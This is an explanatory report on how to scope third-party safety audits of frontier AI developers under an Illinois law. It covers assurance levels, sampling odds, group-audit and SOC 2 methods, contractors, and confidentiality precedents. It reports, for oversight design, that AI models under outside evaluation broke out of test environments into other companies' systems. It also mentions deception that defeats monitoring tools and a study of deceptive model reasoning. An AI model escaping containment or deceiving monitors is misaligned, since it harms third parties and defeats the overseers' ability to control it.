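A product scope invites abstraction errors, the faulty leaps from one part of a company to the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor judges the company by its flagship. A favourable report on the public chatbot says nothing about a custom version whose weights sit in a data centre that a customer controls.
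- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same but its surroundings change. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March with web browsing switched off, and the product team switches it on for some users in April. The March results no longer describe what those users have.
- **Non-compositional safety.** Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it when other software chains together many smaller tool calls. The reverse happens too, since strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.
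- **Boundary mismatch.** The auditor judges the company's security by its public service and misses exposed code repositories or experiment records.

Each of these problems adds units to the list. Portfolio blindness is a reason to visit the researchers and whoever builds models for particular customers. The auditor needs the product team's change history to detect configuration drift, and the composition problem is a reason to visit the engineers who connect models to tools. The auditor can find a boundary mismatch only by seeing the security and infrastructure teams.

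Brundage and colleagues therefore ask the lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. They value governance partly because it helps the auditor interpret the other evidence. An auditor who knows who wrote a test report, and what that person stood to gain from a good result, can better judge how far to trust it.

How thoroughly an auditor can examine these parts depends on the auditor's access and time, which the same paper sorts into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

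| Level | Duration | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the system through an API, with safety filters on and off; an organisation chart; interviews with key staff; signed statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
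| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across safety, security, policy and product | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
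| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independently selected audit teams; short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An audit's scope widens with its access. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and supports relatively few conclusions about the company as a whole. An AAL-2 audit covers company practices more broadly. At AAL-3, everything the company does is presumed to be in scope, and the company has to justify any exclusion.

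Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They estimated that either could cost several million dollars a year. They acknowledge that these estimates are loose guesses.

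The Act specifies no assurance level, so an Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into one of the scheme's levels. AAL-1 seems insufficient, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's own statements largely at face value. The organisational evidence listed for AAL-2 is closer to what the auditor needs. The Act allows the developer to pay for the audit, but an audit funded that way can't qualify as AAL-3, because Brundage and colleagues require the money to come from somebody else at that level.

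A narrow audit avoids abstraction errors if its conclusion is equally narrow. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest sample conclusion for AAL-2: the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure "for this deployment".

### The argument for a narrower audit

An audit can cover too many units to examine any of them well. With a budget of 60 working days, an auditor who covers 12 units has five days for each, enough to read the main policies and interview a few people. Covering only four units allows 15 days for each, enough to compare access logs with approvals and go back to ask about the mismatches. The 12-unit audit may produce a report that includes every unit even though the auditor tested nothing.

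Halving the list of units will cut the cost of an audit by less than half. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers' fees rise with the time they spend, but some costs do not vary with the scope. Managers have to negotiate terms and prepare staff whether the auditor visits four units or 12. Even a modest audit may be too expensive for a small developer.

Security is a better reason for restraint, because every extra file an outsider reads is one more that could leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 in which third parties played a part. The worry is therefore reasonable, though the figure covers all third parties and doesn't show how often auditors are to blame. Homewood and colleagues also point out that a review may uncover weaknesses the company can then fix, which may outweigh the added risk.

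The three packages proposed for companies are called minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive. In the minimalist package, a Big Four accounting firm reads structural documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the safety framework as written, with no fixed schedule. The more ambitious package is annual and adds a firm that specialises in testing AI models, procedural documents, staff interviews and a light set of controls. In the comprehensive package, also annual, the accounting firm works with several kinds of specialist, uses a detailed set of controls, and also examines operational and technical evidence. A company can mix the packages to some extent, but it gains little from hiring model testers who will only see organisation charts, and structural documents alone are probably too general for checking controls.

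Every package covers all the units, but the packages differ in how deeply the reviewer looks. This suggests that an auditor could handle the 60-day problem by keeping every relevant unit on the list and spending more days on those where a failure would matter most. Two days might be enough for the communications staff, while security might need 15. Homewood and colleagues let a company exempt sources of information it finds especially sensitive or costly to provide. That makes sense for a voluntary review, but in Illinois it could conflict with the auditor's right of access.

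The earlier paper leans towards a menu and the later one towards the whole company. The two are not independent, since Brundage, Homewood and several others worked on both.

### An example with 12 units and ten topics

Larkfield is an invented developer, large enough to need an audit in Illinois. It has 12 units: Training, Safety Evaluation, Product, Infrastructure, Security, Policy, Legal, Communications, Internal Audit, Finance, the Executive Office and the Board Safety Committee.

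The table pairs each of the ten topics that the Act requires in a framework with one promise by Larkfield. The third column lists the units with first-hand evidence, meaning records made by people who carried out or checked at least part of what the company promised. A summary that an excluded unit wrote for somebody else doesn't count, because the auditor would be taking that unit's word. The last two columns show how much of the evidence the auditor loses if it cannot examine Security or the Executive Office.

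| Topic in the Act | Larkfield's promise | Units with first-hand evidence | Lost without Security | Lost without the Executive Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Standards and best practices | Compare the framework with new standards every year | Policy, Legal | None | None |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Test every model against written thresholds | Safety Evaluation, Training, Infrastructure | None | None |
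| 3. Mitigations | Switch on the safeguards that the results call for | Safety Evaluation, Product | None | None |
| 4. Review before release or wide internal use | The chief executive reviews the results and safeguards, then signs | Executive Office | None | **All** |
| 5. Third-party assessment | Pay an outside laboratory to test every model | Safety Evaluation, Legal, Finance | None | None |
| 6. Updating the framework | Revise it yearly; the chief executive approves changes | Policy, Communications, Executive Office | None | Some |
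| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Check every opening of the weight store within a day | Security | **All** | None |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Investigate every alert; notify the state on time | Security, Legal | Some | None |
| 9. Internal governance | Give a named officer the power to stop releases; check yearly that it works | Executive Office, Internal Audit, Board Safety Committee | None | Some |
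| 10. Risks from internal use | Monitor internal AI agents; the chief executive approves wider permissions | Security, Executive Office | Some | Some |

Only Security can show the auditor whether Larkfield guards its unreleased weights, and only the Executive Office can show whether anyone reviewed the test results before a release. The evaluators can prove that they sent the results to the Executive Office, but not that the chief executive read them. Security and the Executive Office can each provide evidence on topic 10, but no other unit can, so if the company keeps both out of the audit, three of the ten topics have no evidence.

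The partial losses are easier to miss. For incidents, Legal can still show the auditor every notice that Larkfield sent to the state, with its date, and all of them may be on time. But an alert that Security ignored never reached Legal, so Legal's file will look perfect whether or not Security investigates its alerts. An auditor who sees only that file should draw conclusions only about the notices.

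Finance is on the list because its invoices can show whether Larkfield paid the outside laboratory for each model. The list excludes Finance's payroll and tax work and Product's work on pricing.

All this depends on how Larkfield divides its work. If Infrastructure kept its own record of the daily checks on the weight store, the auditor could still check topic 7 without Security. Another developer might spread release decisions over four committees, so the auditor has to draw up a new table for each company. For Illinois, the table would also need rows for the Section 10 duties that fall outside the framework.

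### Choosing units at random

Larkfield's auditor has money to audit only four units. Drawing so few at random from a short list would miss a lot, although it would seem fair and no manager could complain of being singled out.

If a company has N units, d of them deviate from the requirements, and the auditor tests n at random, the chance of missing every deviating unit is:

**P(miss all) = C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

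An audit that examines four of 12 units can choose them in 495 ways. If one unit deviates, 330 of those choices leave it out, so an audit that chooses at random misses it 67% of the time. If two deviate, 210 choices leave out both, so the audit misses both 42% of the time. If three deviate, it misses all three about 25% of the time.

These figures make the audit look more reliable than it is, because they are based on the assumption that testing a unit always exposes its deviation. If the auditor spots the problem only half the time, the chance of missing a single deviating unit rises to 83%. Testing more units lowers the chance slowly. Even if testing always exposed the deviation, the auditor would have to test 11 of the 12 units to get the chance of missing it below 10%.

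A random draw of four units from the table leaves out both Security and the Executive Office 42% of the time and includes both only 9% of the time. Yet four units can give the auditor some evidence on all ten topics if they are Security, the Executive Office, Safety Evaluation and either Policy or Legal. Of the 495 possible combinations, only these two work. An auditor can use the table to choose one of them, while a random draw would produce one about 0.4% of the time.

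The usual compromise is to audit four units each year in rotation, so that all 12 are covered within three years. But a deviation could go unexamined for two years, and staff who know that their unit's audit is far off can become less careful. Homewood and colleagues mention a similar problem with annual reviews, since employees may temporarily change their habits around review time.

Random selection is more useful inside a unit. In the approach that Homewood and colleagues describe, the assessor tests a random set of controls for each objective, so no objective is left out by chance. The auditor can also sample records. If people opened Larkfield's weight store 200 times last year and Security skipped its check on ten of those openings, an auditor who examines 30 openings at random will miss all ten about 19% of the time, by the same formula. That risk is tolerable for a few days' work.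 If Security skipped only one check, the chance of missing it is 85%. Sampling therefore suits frequent, routine steps. If Larkfield releases only six models in a year, the auditor should read all six approvals.

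## Subsidiaries, parent companies, contractors and government-work units

Larkfield was an easy example because all 12 units belonged to one company. Many developers divide the same work among several legal entities. A nonprofit may appoint the company's directors, a sister company may run the data centre, and an outside firm may test the models. An auditor who looks only at the entity that signed the audit contract can miss the entity that decided to release a model. But following every ownership link may lead the auditor to businesses unrelated to AI, such as a rocket factory.

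### Five questions about control

Ownership doesn't settle which entities belong in the audit. In Illinois, an affiliate's revenue counts towards the threshold for an audit, but the affiliate doesn't have to submit to one. It is more useful to ask what each entity does, or could do, in this order:

1. **Who starts or runs the training?** The Illinois duties fall on whoever trains a frontier model or initiates its training, so the answer identifies the developer. The auditor can look for the people who committed the computing time and the people who could have cancelled the run.
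2. **Who holds the model weights?** This means anyone who could copy or delete them, which may not be their legal owner. Backups count, and so do copies at a customer's or evaluator's site.
3. **Who can approve or stop a release?** A parent company may have a veto that the lab's own procedures never mention.
4. **Who employs the staff?** An employer can tell people to talk to the auditor. If the evaluators take instructions from the lab but are on another company's payroll, the auditor needs both companies to cooperate.
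5. **Who can order people to produce records?** Often it is the parent's legal department. With a supplier, it may be whoever has a contractual right to inspect.

The auditor asks about records last because that question concerns access. Asking it first would tend to limit the audit to what the signing company already had in its files.

The answers will often be different entities. Suppose Larkfield's owner, Northgate Holdings, moves the weight store to Larkfield's sister company, Northgate Cloud, gives its own technology committee a veto over releases, and transfers the safety evaluators to a British subsidiary.

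| Question | Answer | What the auditor examines there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts or runs the training? | Larkfield | Compliance with every requirement |
| Who holds the weights? | Northgate Cloud | The weight store, its access logs and the staff who guard it |
| Who can approve or stop a release? | Larkfield's chief executive, subject to Northgate Holdings' veto | The parent committee's decisions about Larkfield's models |
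| Who employs the staff? | Larkfield; the British subsidiary for evaluators | The evaluators and their files |
| Who can order people to produce records? | Northgate Holdings | Nothing further, but the auditor needs its written instruction to the other companies |

Larkfield is still the audited developer because it trains the models. The audit covers the other companies only for the activity listed in the table, so it excludes Northgate Cloud's web hosting for other customers. Larkfield keeps its duties even when another company does the work. If Northgate Cloud leaves the weight store unsecured, Larkfield has failed to do what it promised in its framework, although no Larkfield employee made the mistake.

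The auditor should get Northgate Holdings to sign the audit contract, or a separate letter promising access, before the work starts. Northgate's lawyers may worry that signing would concede that the parent is itself a developer. The letter can state that Northgate does not concede this by giving access.

Identifying the developer is harder when both companies could be said to have trained the model, for example because the parent ordered the run and the lab carried it out. Both might then be developers under the Illinois wording. A cautious auditor would gather evidence from both and write a separate conclusion on each. If the companies dispute the parent's status, the auditor can record the dispute in the scope and collect the evidence without waiting for the lawyers to resolve it.

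### How group auditors choose where to look

Financial auditors deal with this problem whenever a company has subsidiaries. Their main international rules for it are in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. The Illinois Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, so ISA 600 is a model for a safety audit and probably not a binding rule.

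Under ISA 600, the lead auditor, called the group auditor, divides the group into components and decides which to examine. A component can be a legal entity, a business unit, a function, an activity or a mixture. The auditor may treat similar subsidiaries as one component if they share a location, managers and internal controls. A service centre that serves several subsidiaries can be a separate component. By the same logic, a safety auditor could treat Northgate Cloud's weight store as one component even if four labs in the group kept weights there.

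Auditors use professional judgement to choose which components to examine. The IAASB lists factors that should influence the choice, including newly formed or acquired entities, significant changes within an entity, unusual transactions, and weaknesses found in earlier audits. A recently acquired lab would therefore deserve more attention than one whose controls had worked for years. Even when auditors examine only some components, their risk assessment still has to cover every entity in the group's accounts.

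Dividing an audit also creates what ISA 600 calls aggregation risk. Several errors, each too small to matter in its own subsidiary, can add up to a serious one for the group. Financial auditors respond by setting a lower threshold for errors in each component than for the whole. Safety deviations don't add up in dollars, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose auditors work separately at eight subsidiaries, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious deviation that the auditors miss. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one missed deviation in the group is:

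**1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%**

To bring the group figure down to 5%, the auditors would have to reduce the chance at each subsidiary to about 0.6%. That would be expensive, so where the subsidiaries actually use the same system, it makes sense to test its controls once, centrally.

The group auditor can ask another firm to examine a component. This could suit a safety audit, since few firms understand corporate governance, data-centre security and dangerous biology equally well. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium where one auditor lacks the expertise. Under ISA 600, the group auditor has to check the other firm's competence, make sure it has enough time, direct and review its work, and hold it to the group audit's independence rules even if its local rules are looser. If the other firm has broken those rules and hasn't fixed the breach, the group auditor can't use its work.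 An Illinois auditor should apply the same independence test to subcontractors, because the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

The lead auditor may also be able to use existing audits, such as another firm's examination of Northgate Cloud's access controls, but only after checking that the earlier work covered the weight store and the months being audited.

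Sometimes a group owns only a minority stake in a company and can't order it to do anything. The IAASB suggests checking the joint venture agreement for access rights, asking the group's representatives on the company's board what they can provide, and using published information. If the venture builds a model, a shareholder's right to quarterly accounts won't cover the training logs, so the partners need to agree on access for safety auditors when they set up the venture.

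A group audit report ordinarily does not mention the other firms involved. The lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole opinion, and a reader usually can't tell who visited which subsidiary. ISA 600 allows the report to refer to another auditor if the law requires it, provided the report makes clear that this does not reduce the lead auditor's responsibility. The Illinois Act requires a list of the personnel involved in the audit, along with its methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. A reader of an audit under the Act could therefore learn more about who did the work than a shareholder normally does, unless the developer redacts that information.

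### Suppliers that a SOC 2 report includes or carves out

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls of a service provider, such as a cloud host. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Many service providers depend on suppliers of their own, and the report can handle a supplier in two ways.

*Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2017), a standard from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) for related reports on financial controls, clearly defines the inclusive and carve-out methods. Under the inclusive method, the description and the audit both cover the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the company describes what the supplier does, but the audit excludes the supplier's controls. The auditor still examines how the company monitors the supplier, but may only check that someone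 read the supplier's own audit report.

Under a carve-out, the company must also describe the types of controls it expects the supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs, an accounting firm. A reader can compare that list with the supplier's own report, if there is one. The inclusive method requires more of the supplier. According to Linford & Co, an audit firm, the supplier's managers must make their own formal statement and sign a letter of representation, and the auditor must test the supplier's relevant controls. A large cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to do this for one of them.

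| Report | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group audit under ISA 600 | The lead auditor answers for the opinion on the whole group | How closely anyone examined a particular subsidiary |
| SOC 2 with the supplier carved out | How the company's own controls fared, including its monitoring of the supplier | Whether the supplier's controls worked |
| SOC 2 with the supplier included | How the supplier's relevant controls fared as well | Anything about services or suppliers outside the description |

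The reader also needs to know whether the report is type 1 or type 2. A type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. A type 1 report dated 1 March is therefore not evidence that anyone used the controls in April.

In a group audit, the auditor selects the components, whereas in SOC 2, management may choose whether to include a supplier or carve it out, as *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains. The AUASB standard limits management's freedom a little. The auditor shouldn't accept a scope so narrow that the report is unlikely to be useful, and needs a reasonable justification for any change the company requests partway through.

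The group method is the better starting point for a safety compliance audit because it lets the auditor choose the units. The Illinois auditor's assessment of internal controls must also cover the senior staff responsible for implementation by the developer, its employees "and its contractors", so a developer can hardly exclude its management of contractors from the audit.

SOC for Cybersecurity, a less familiar accounting product, comes closer to what Illinois needs. It generally covers a whole organisation, and managers are responsible for every control in their cybersecurity programme, including those that a third party operates. The company's description must address those controls too, although the auditor may still struggle to test a supplier's work.

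### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described its structure as "nonprofit in control, public benefit corporation sits under it" (MLex, *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval*, 2025). The nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation, and the corporation is OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Judging from the available terms, OpenAI Group appears to train the models, hold the weights and employ most of the staff. Conditions published in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) give the Foundation access to the company's models and employees, which it would hardly need if it already held the models and employed the staff itself. The company is therefore the natural subject of the audit.

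The Foundation appears to hold the power to stop a release, because its board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the original restructuring plan, describes this power as part of a wider right to approve safety and security decisions. Weissman, a critic quoted in the Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

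An auditor can set the scope without settling that argument. The committee's formal power to stop releases is enough to bring its work into the audit, and the auditor could check its records to see whether it has ever used that power. What a board committee must show the auditor is a separate question. The Foundation's grants can stay out of the audit because they are unrelated to the requirements.

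An auditor may need the Foundation's agreement as well as the company's to get the committee's records. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it considerable leverage if the company withholds a file, but the company has no such power over the Foundation. The Delaware conditions also required that, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. This makes the chair more independent, but the company then can't instruct him as one of its own directors. The Foundation should therefore promise the auditor access directly.

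Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's charter must require its directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states obtained. However, it is a promise to the states, and it becomes a requirement of the Illinois audit only if OpenAI also puts it in its framework. If the parties want the auditor to examine it, they should add it to the criteria explicitly.

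Google DeepMind is hard to separate from the rest of Google. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. An auditor who assumed that the lab was the whole developer could miss the Google engineers who run the data centres and the product teams who put Gemini models into search and email. Asking about weights and releases would lead the auditor to those teams wherever they sit on the organisation chart. The audit would normally leave out road testing at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

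Google signed the White House accord, but investors elect independent directors to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The committee that receives the auditor's findings may therefore be Alphabet's.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, so an auditor first has to establish whether xAI still starts its own training runs or SpaceX does. The Illinois disclosure statement should help, because a developer has to list every name under which it does business and renew the statement when a model's ownership changes.

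Which company counts as the developer could change which requirements apply. Suppose SpaceX engineers use an xAI model to write software. If SpaceX is the developer, that looks like internal use, which the framework has to address. If xAI is a separate developer, it may be supplying the model to a third party, which would count as deployment and could require a transparency report. The Act defines neither "internal use" nor "third party", so a group could describe the same arrangement as internal when asked about deployment and as external when asked about internal use. The auditor should ask for one written description and apply it throughout. Google's divisions raise the same issue if they are separate legal entities.

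### The incidents at Irregular

Irregular is an outside firm that evaluates AI models. According to disclosures by Meta and Google, models being tested there entered other companies' systems in 2026. A test environment is supposed to keep a model away from real targets, so some control evidently failed. An auditor of either developer would want to know which one, and who has the records.

The evaluation firm would probably have some of the evidence. Its network settings would show whether the model could reach the internet, and its activity logs would show what the model did and when somebody stopped it. The developer would have the contract, the instructions for the test, and a record of which safeguards it had switched off. If the firm reached the model through the developer's own servers, the developer should also have a log of every request. The companies whose systems the models entered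 have records too, but an AI developer's auditor can only ask for them.

An auditor who read only the developer's file could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the contract required an isolated network, and the evaluation firm confirmed by email that it had one. The developer's paperwork would be in order, but an auditor who treated the firm as a carve-out could report only that the developer had set a sensible condition and asked about it, not that the network was isolated. To find that out, the auditor would need the firm's network settings from the day of the test, or another auditor's examination of them.

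The developer may also have made the mistake itself. It might have accidentally told the contractor to test against live systems, or ignored an alert from its own servers. An auditor who started with the contractor would then be investigating the wrong organisation. It is better to start with the instruction for the test and follow it through both organisations until their records differ.

These incidents also show why an auditor shouldn't rely on official incident reports to find the contractors that matter. Under the Illinois definition, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A model could break into another company during an evaluation without triggering a report to the state. The developer may still have promised in its framework to keep outside tests contained, so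 the auditor should ask for a list of all evaluation contractors and of the incidents they reported.

Several developers may use the same evaluator, so one independent examination of its test network could serve all their auditors and spare the evaluator from answering the same questions for each one. Each auditor would still have to check that the examination covered the network used for its own client, and the evaluator would have to keep each client's results from the other clients.

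Developers can prepare for this by including a contract clause that lets the safety auditor interview the contractor's staff and read its logs. Such a clause is easy to agree on before a test begins, but the contractor's lawyers may be less willing to grant that access after an incident.

### Units that do classified or defence work

Some developers have units that adapt models for military or intelligence agencies. These units may train their own version of a model or keep a copy of the weights on a government network. The five questions apply to them as to any other unit, but federal secrecy rules may prevent the auditor from collecting some of the answers.

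To read classified information in the United States, a person normally needs a government decision that they are eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The need to know must relate to an authorised government function, and an agency might reasonably doubt that a private firm's audit under state law qualifies. The developer can't waive these requirements, and the Illinois right of access doesn't override them, because a state law can't authorise an auditor to read federal secrets.

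Defence work can include a lot that isn't classified, such as selling an ordinary chatbot to an army payroll office. Export-control rules can keep foreign members of the audit team from seeing some unclassified technical data that their colleagues may be able to read. When a manager says that a unit is off limits, the auditor should ask which contract restricts access, which agency controls the information, and which of the unit's records the restriction covers. Training approvals, staffing lists and records of who moved the weights to the government network may be unclassified.

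For the rest, one option is to use cleared auditors, though not everyone on the team needs clearance. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing especially sensitive material on site with only part of an audit team, and the same division works here. The cleared members read the records in a secure room and tell the lead auditor as much as the rules allow. But the agency has to agree and may insist on checking whatever the auditors write, and clearances can take months. The lead auditor may also have to sign a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Under ISA 600, the lead would be expected to direct and review that work, so a lead without clearance should either put a cleared colleague in charge of that part or narrow the conclusion.

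The agency's written assurance that the unit is secure would be weaker evidence. The agency may know the unit well, but it is the customer, and the auditor can't inspect the work behind the assurance. The auditor could cite it as the agency's view but shouldn't present it as an audit finding.

If nobody suitable can get access, the remaining option is a stated carve-out. The auditor should still examine the developer's controls at the boundary, as with a SOC 2 supplier. This means checking which model version went to the government network, who approved the transfer, how many copies of the weights went with it, and whether anyone brought a modified version back into the company. Unclassified records may be enough to establish all of this, even if the auditor never learns what the agency does with the model.

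The carve-out has to cover only what the secrecy rules restrict. Suppose a 40-person unit has three people on a classified contract and 37 adapting models for civilian agencies. The rules may bar the auditor from the three people's files, but they are no reason to exclude the other 37 from the audit. If the three use the company's main store of model weights, its access logs also stay in the audit.

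Redactions can also remove any mention of a secret unit from the published report. When a developer redacts the report on national security grounds, the Illinois Act requires it to describe the redaction only as far as those concerns permit. If the developer redacts the paragraph about the carve-out but leaves a general statement that it complied, readers will take the statement to cover everything. The auditor can guard against this by limiting the conclusion, for example to the activities listed in the public scope.

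## Whether internal safety and security teams can be exempt

Few developers can cite federal secrecy rules for most of their work, but any developer can argue that its internal safety and security teams should be exempt from the audit. The Illinois Act doesn't exempt these teams, although a company could still claim that their files aren't "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Under the White House accord, a company could write an exemption into its contract with the auditor. Most arguments for such an exemption include a good reason to protect particular records.

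### Whether staff write less candidly for outside readers

An engineer who expects an outside auditor to read her internal review may write that monitoring "could be improved" instead of "our monitor misses about half of these attempts", or she may phone a colleague and write nothing. Her managers would then miss information they need about the company's weaknesses, and the auditor would find less in the company's records.

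Staff in Illinois would have some reason to be cautious. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may not redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

The Illinois General Assembly exempted the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so members of the public can't use the act to get them from the agency or the attorney general. That exemption covers only public-records requests, and a court in a private lawsuit might still order the company to hand over the engineer's review.

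American aviation regulators still protect a company's criticism of itself in several ways, while the American medical device regulator recently withdrew a protection it had offered for decades.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves voluntary programmes in which airline employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes the procedure. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it. A committee of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews the report and tries to agree on whether to accept it and what should follow, such as retraining. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept the report. Once the committee has accepted the report and the pilot has completed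 the retraining, the FAA takes no action against her.

The committee excludes reports of reckless violations from this protection and, apart from a narrow exception for emergencies, intentional ones. It also excludes events that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If air traffic controllers separately report the same climb, the FAA can still investigate it using their evidence.

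A separate regulation, the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), deals with confidentiality. Its current text is in the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*. Before protecting a type of information, the FAA must find that:

- people provide it voluntarily;
- it concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
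- receiving it helps the FAA carry out its safety and security responsibilities;
- withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities.

The FAA then refuses public-records requests for the information, but a court can order its release. Other agencies can get it only if they promise in writing to protect it and to restrict who sees it. The statute behind the regulation, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

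According to the FAA, much of the safety data from these programmes would otherwise be unobtainable. The FAA is judging its own programmes and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a pilot who expects a penalty has little reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed.

None of this exempts an airline's safety staff from scrutiny. The FAA's inspector sits on the committee and can read the reports. The committee checks every year whether its corrective actions worked, and the parties review the whole programme every two years. An airline may decline a recommendation to fix a wider problem, but the programme's database must include the reason. The confidentiality rule covers only voluntary information. If an AI developer has to test its models and control access to their weights, it would be hard to call the resulting records voluntary.

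A developer could still copy the protection for individuals. Larkfield, the invented company, might invite engineers to report checks they had skipped and promise not to punish honest mistakes. The auditor could read the reports with names removed and see whether managers fixed the problems. But neither Larkfield nor its auditor can promise that the attorney general won't act, so Larkfield's engineers would have less protection than pilots do.

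### Why the FDA began reading internal audits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to tell its inspectors not to review or copy a company's internal quality audits during routine inspections, so that companies would make those audits "candid and meaningful" (FDA, 2007). Inspectors could instead ask for written certification that the company had done its audits and corrected the problems. The policy dated from 1978 for laboratories and 1996 for makers of medical devices.

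This was the closest either industry came to an exemption, and it was narrow. Inspectors could read the audits in some investigations of clinical trials, in litigation, and under a warrant. Otherwise a company could withhold its auditors' opinions of the factory, but inspectors always had access to the records it must keep of its investigations into product failures and manufacturing errors.

The policy ended for device makers on 2 February 2026. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports, even those from before that date, including audits whose writers expected the FDA not to see them. An AI developer's staff might reasonably wonder how long a similar promise to them would last.

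The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains the change. Several commenters had warned that companies needed the exception to keep their audit reports complete and useful. The FDA replied that it wanted to align its rules with those of other countries, where regulators and approved auditors could already read these reports. It expected little extra work for companies, since they keep the reports anyway, and noted that its inspectors already had access to much of the underlying information, such as complaints, product defects and corrective actions. It also called strong internal audits fundamental to the culture of quality it expects companies to embrace.

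These reasons do not refute the commenters, because the FDA did not compare reports from before and after a regulator gained access and so could not show that reports would stay candid. Regulators in other countries do have access, which suggests that companies can run internal audits even when regulators read them, though perhaps with blander wording.

There is little evidence so far. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports from a conference in May that the FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the new rule. An FDA official said inspectors need a reason to open the internal files, such as a problem with the company's risk management. One lawyer on the panel thought it was too early to judge the effect on candour. A lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said the company had trained its staff on the change and was being "more careful" with the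 language in its audits, so that they presented the context accurately. This care could make the reports more accurate, more guarded, or both.

The candour argument therefore supports some protection for people who report problems, and perhaps for the exact words of their reports. An auditor can describe the monitoring failure without quoting or naming the engineer. The argument doesn't justify withholding the monitoring logs, because software produces those whether or not anyone expects an auditor to read them.

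### Security files, test results and employee investigations

A thief could use a list of unfixed weaknesses in the weight store to decide where to start. Every additional reader could lose the list, sell it or be tricked into revealing it by a fraudulent email. An audit firm that works for several developers might also become a more attractive target than any one of them. A security chief may therefore want as few readers as possible, even if they trust the auditors.

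Letting auditors read a file adds to the risk of a leak, and how much that matters depends on the harm a leak would do. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking a given file in a year, independently of the others. Three auditors then add between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a leak, whether two employees or 200 can already read the file. So it makes sense to keep auditors away from the few files that would do most harm if leaked, unless the audit requires them. For the list of weaknesses, the auditor mainly needs to know when staff found each one, how serious it was and when they fixed it. Staff can hide the technical details and let one auditor inspect a few complete entries on the premises.

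Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning traces of its o3 and o4-mini models so that Apollo could study deceptive behaviour. This was a model evaluation rather than a compliance audit, but it is evidence that a frontier developer can control an outsider's access to sensitive material without refusing it.

Test results can themselves be hazardous. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the test transcript may be a partial set of instructions. Someone could also learn from the questions alone which steps experts find hardest. A safety team has good reason to keep such material from an accounting firm conducting the audit.

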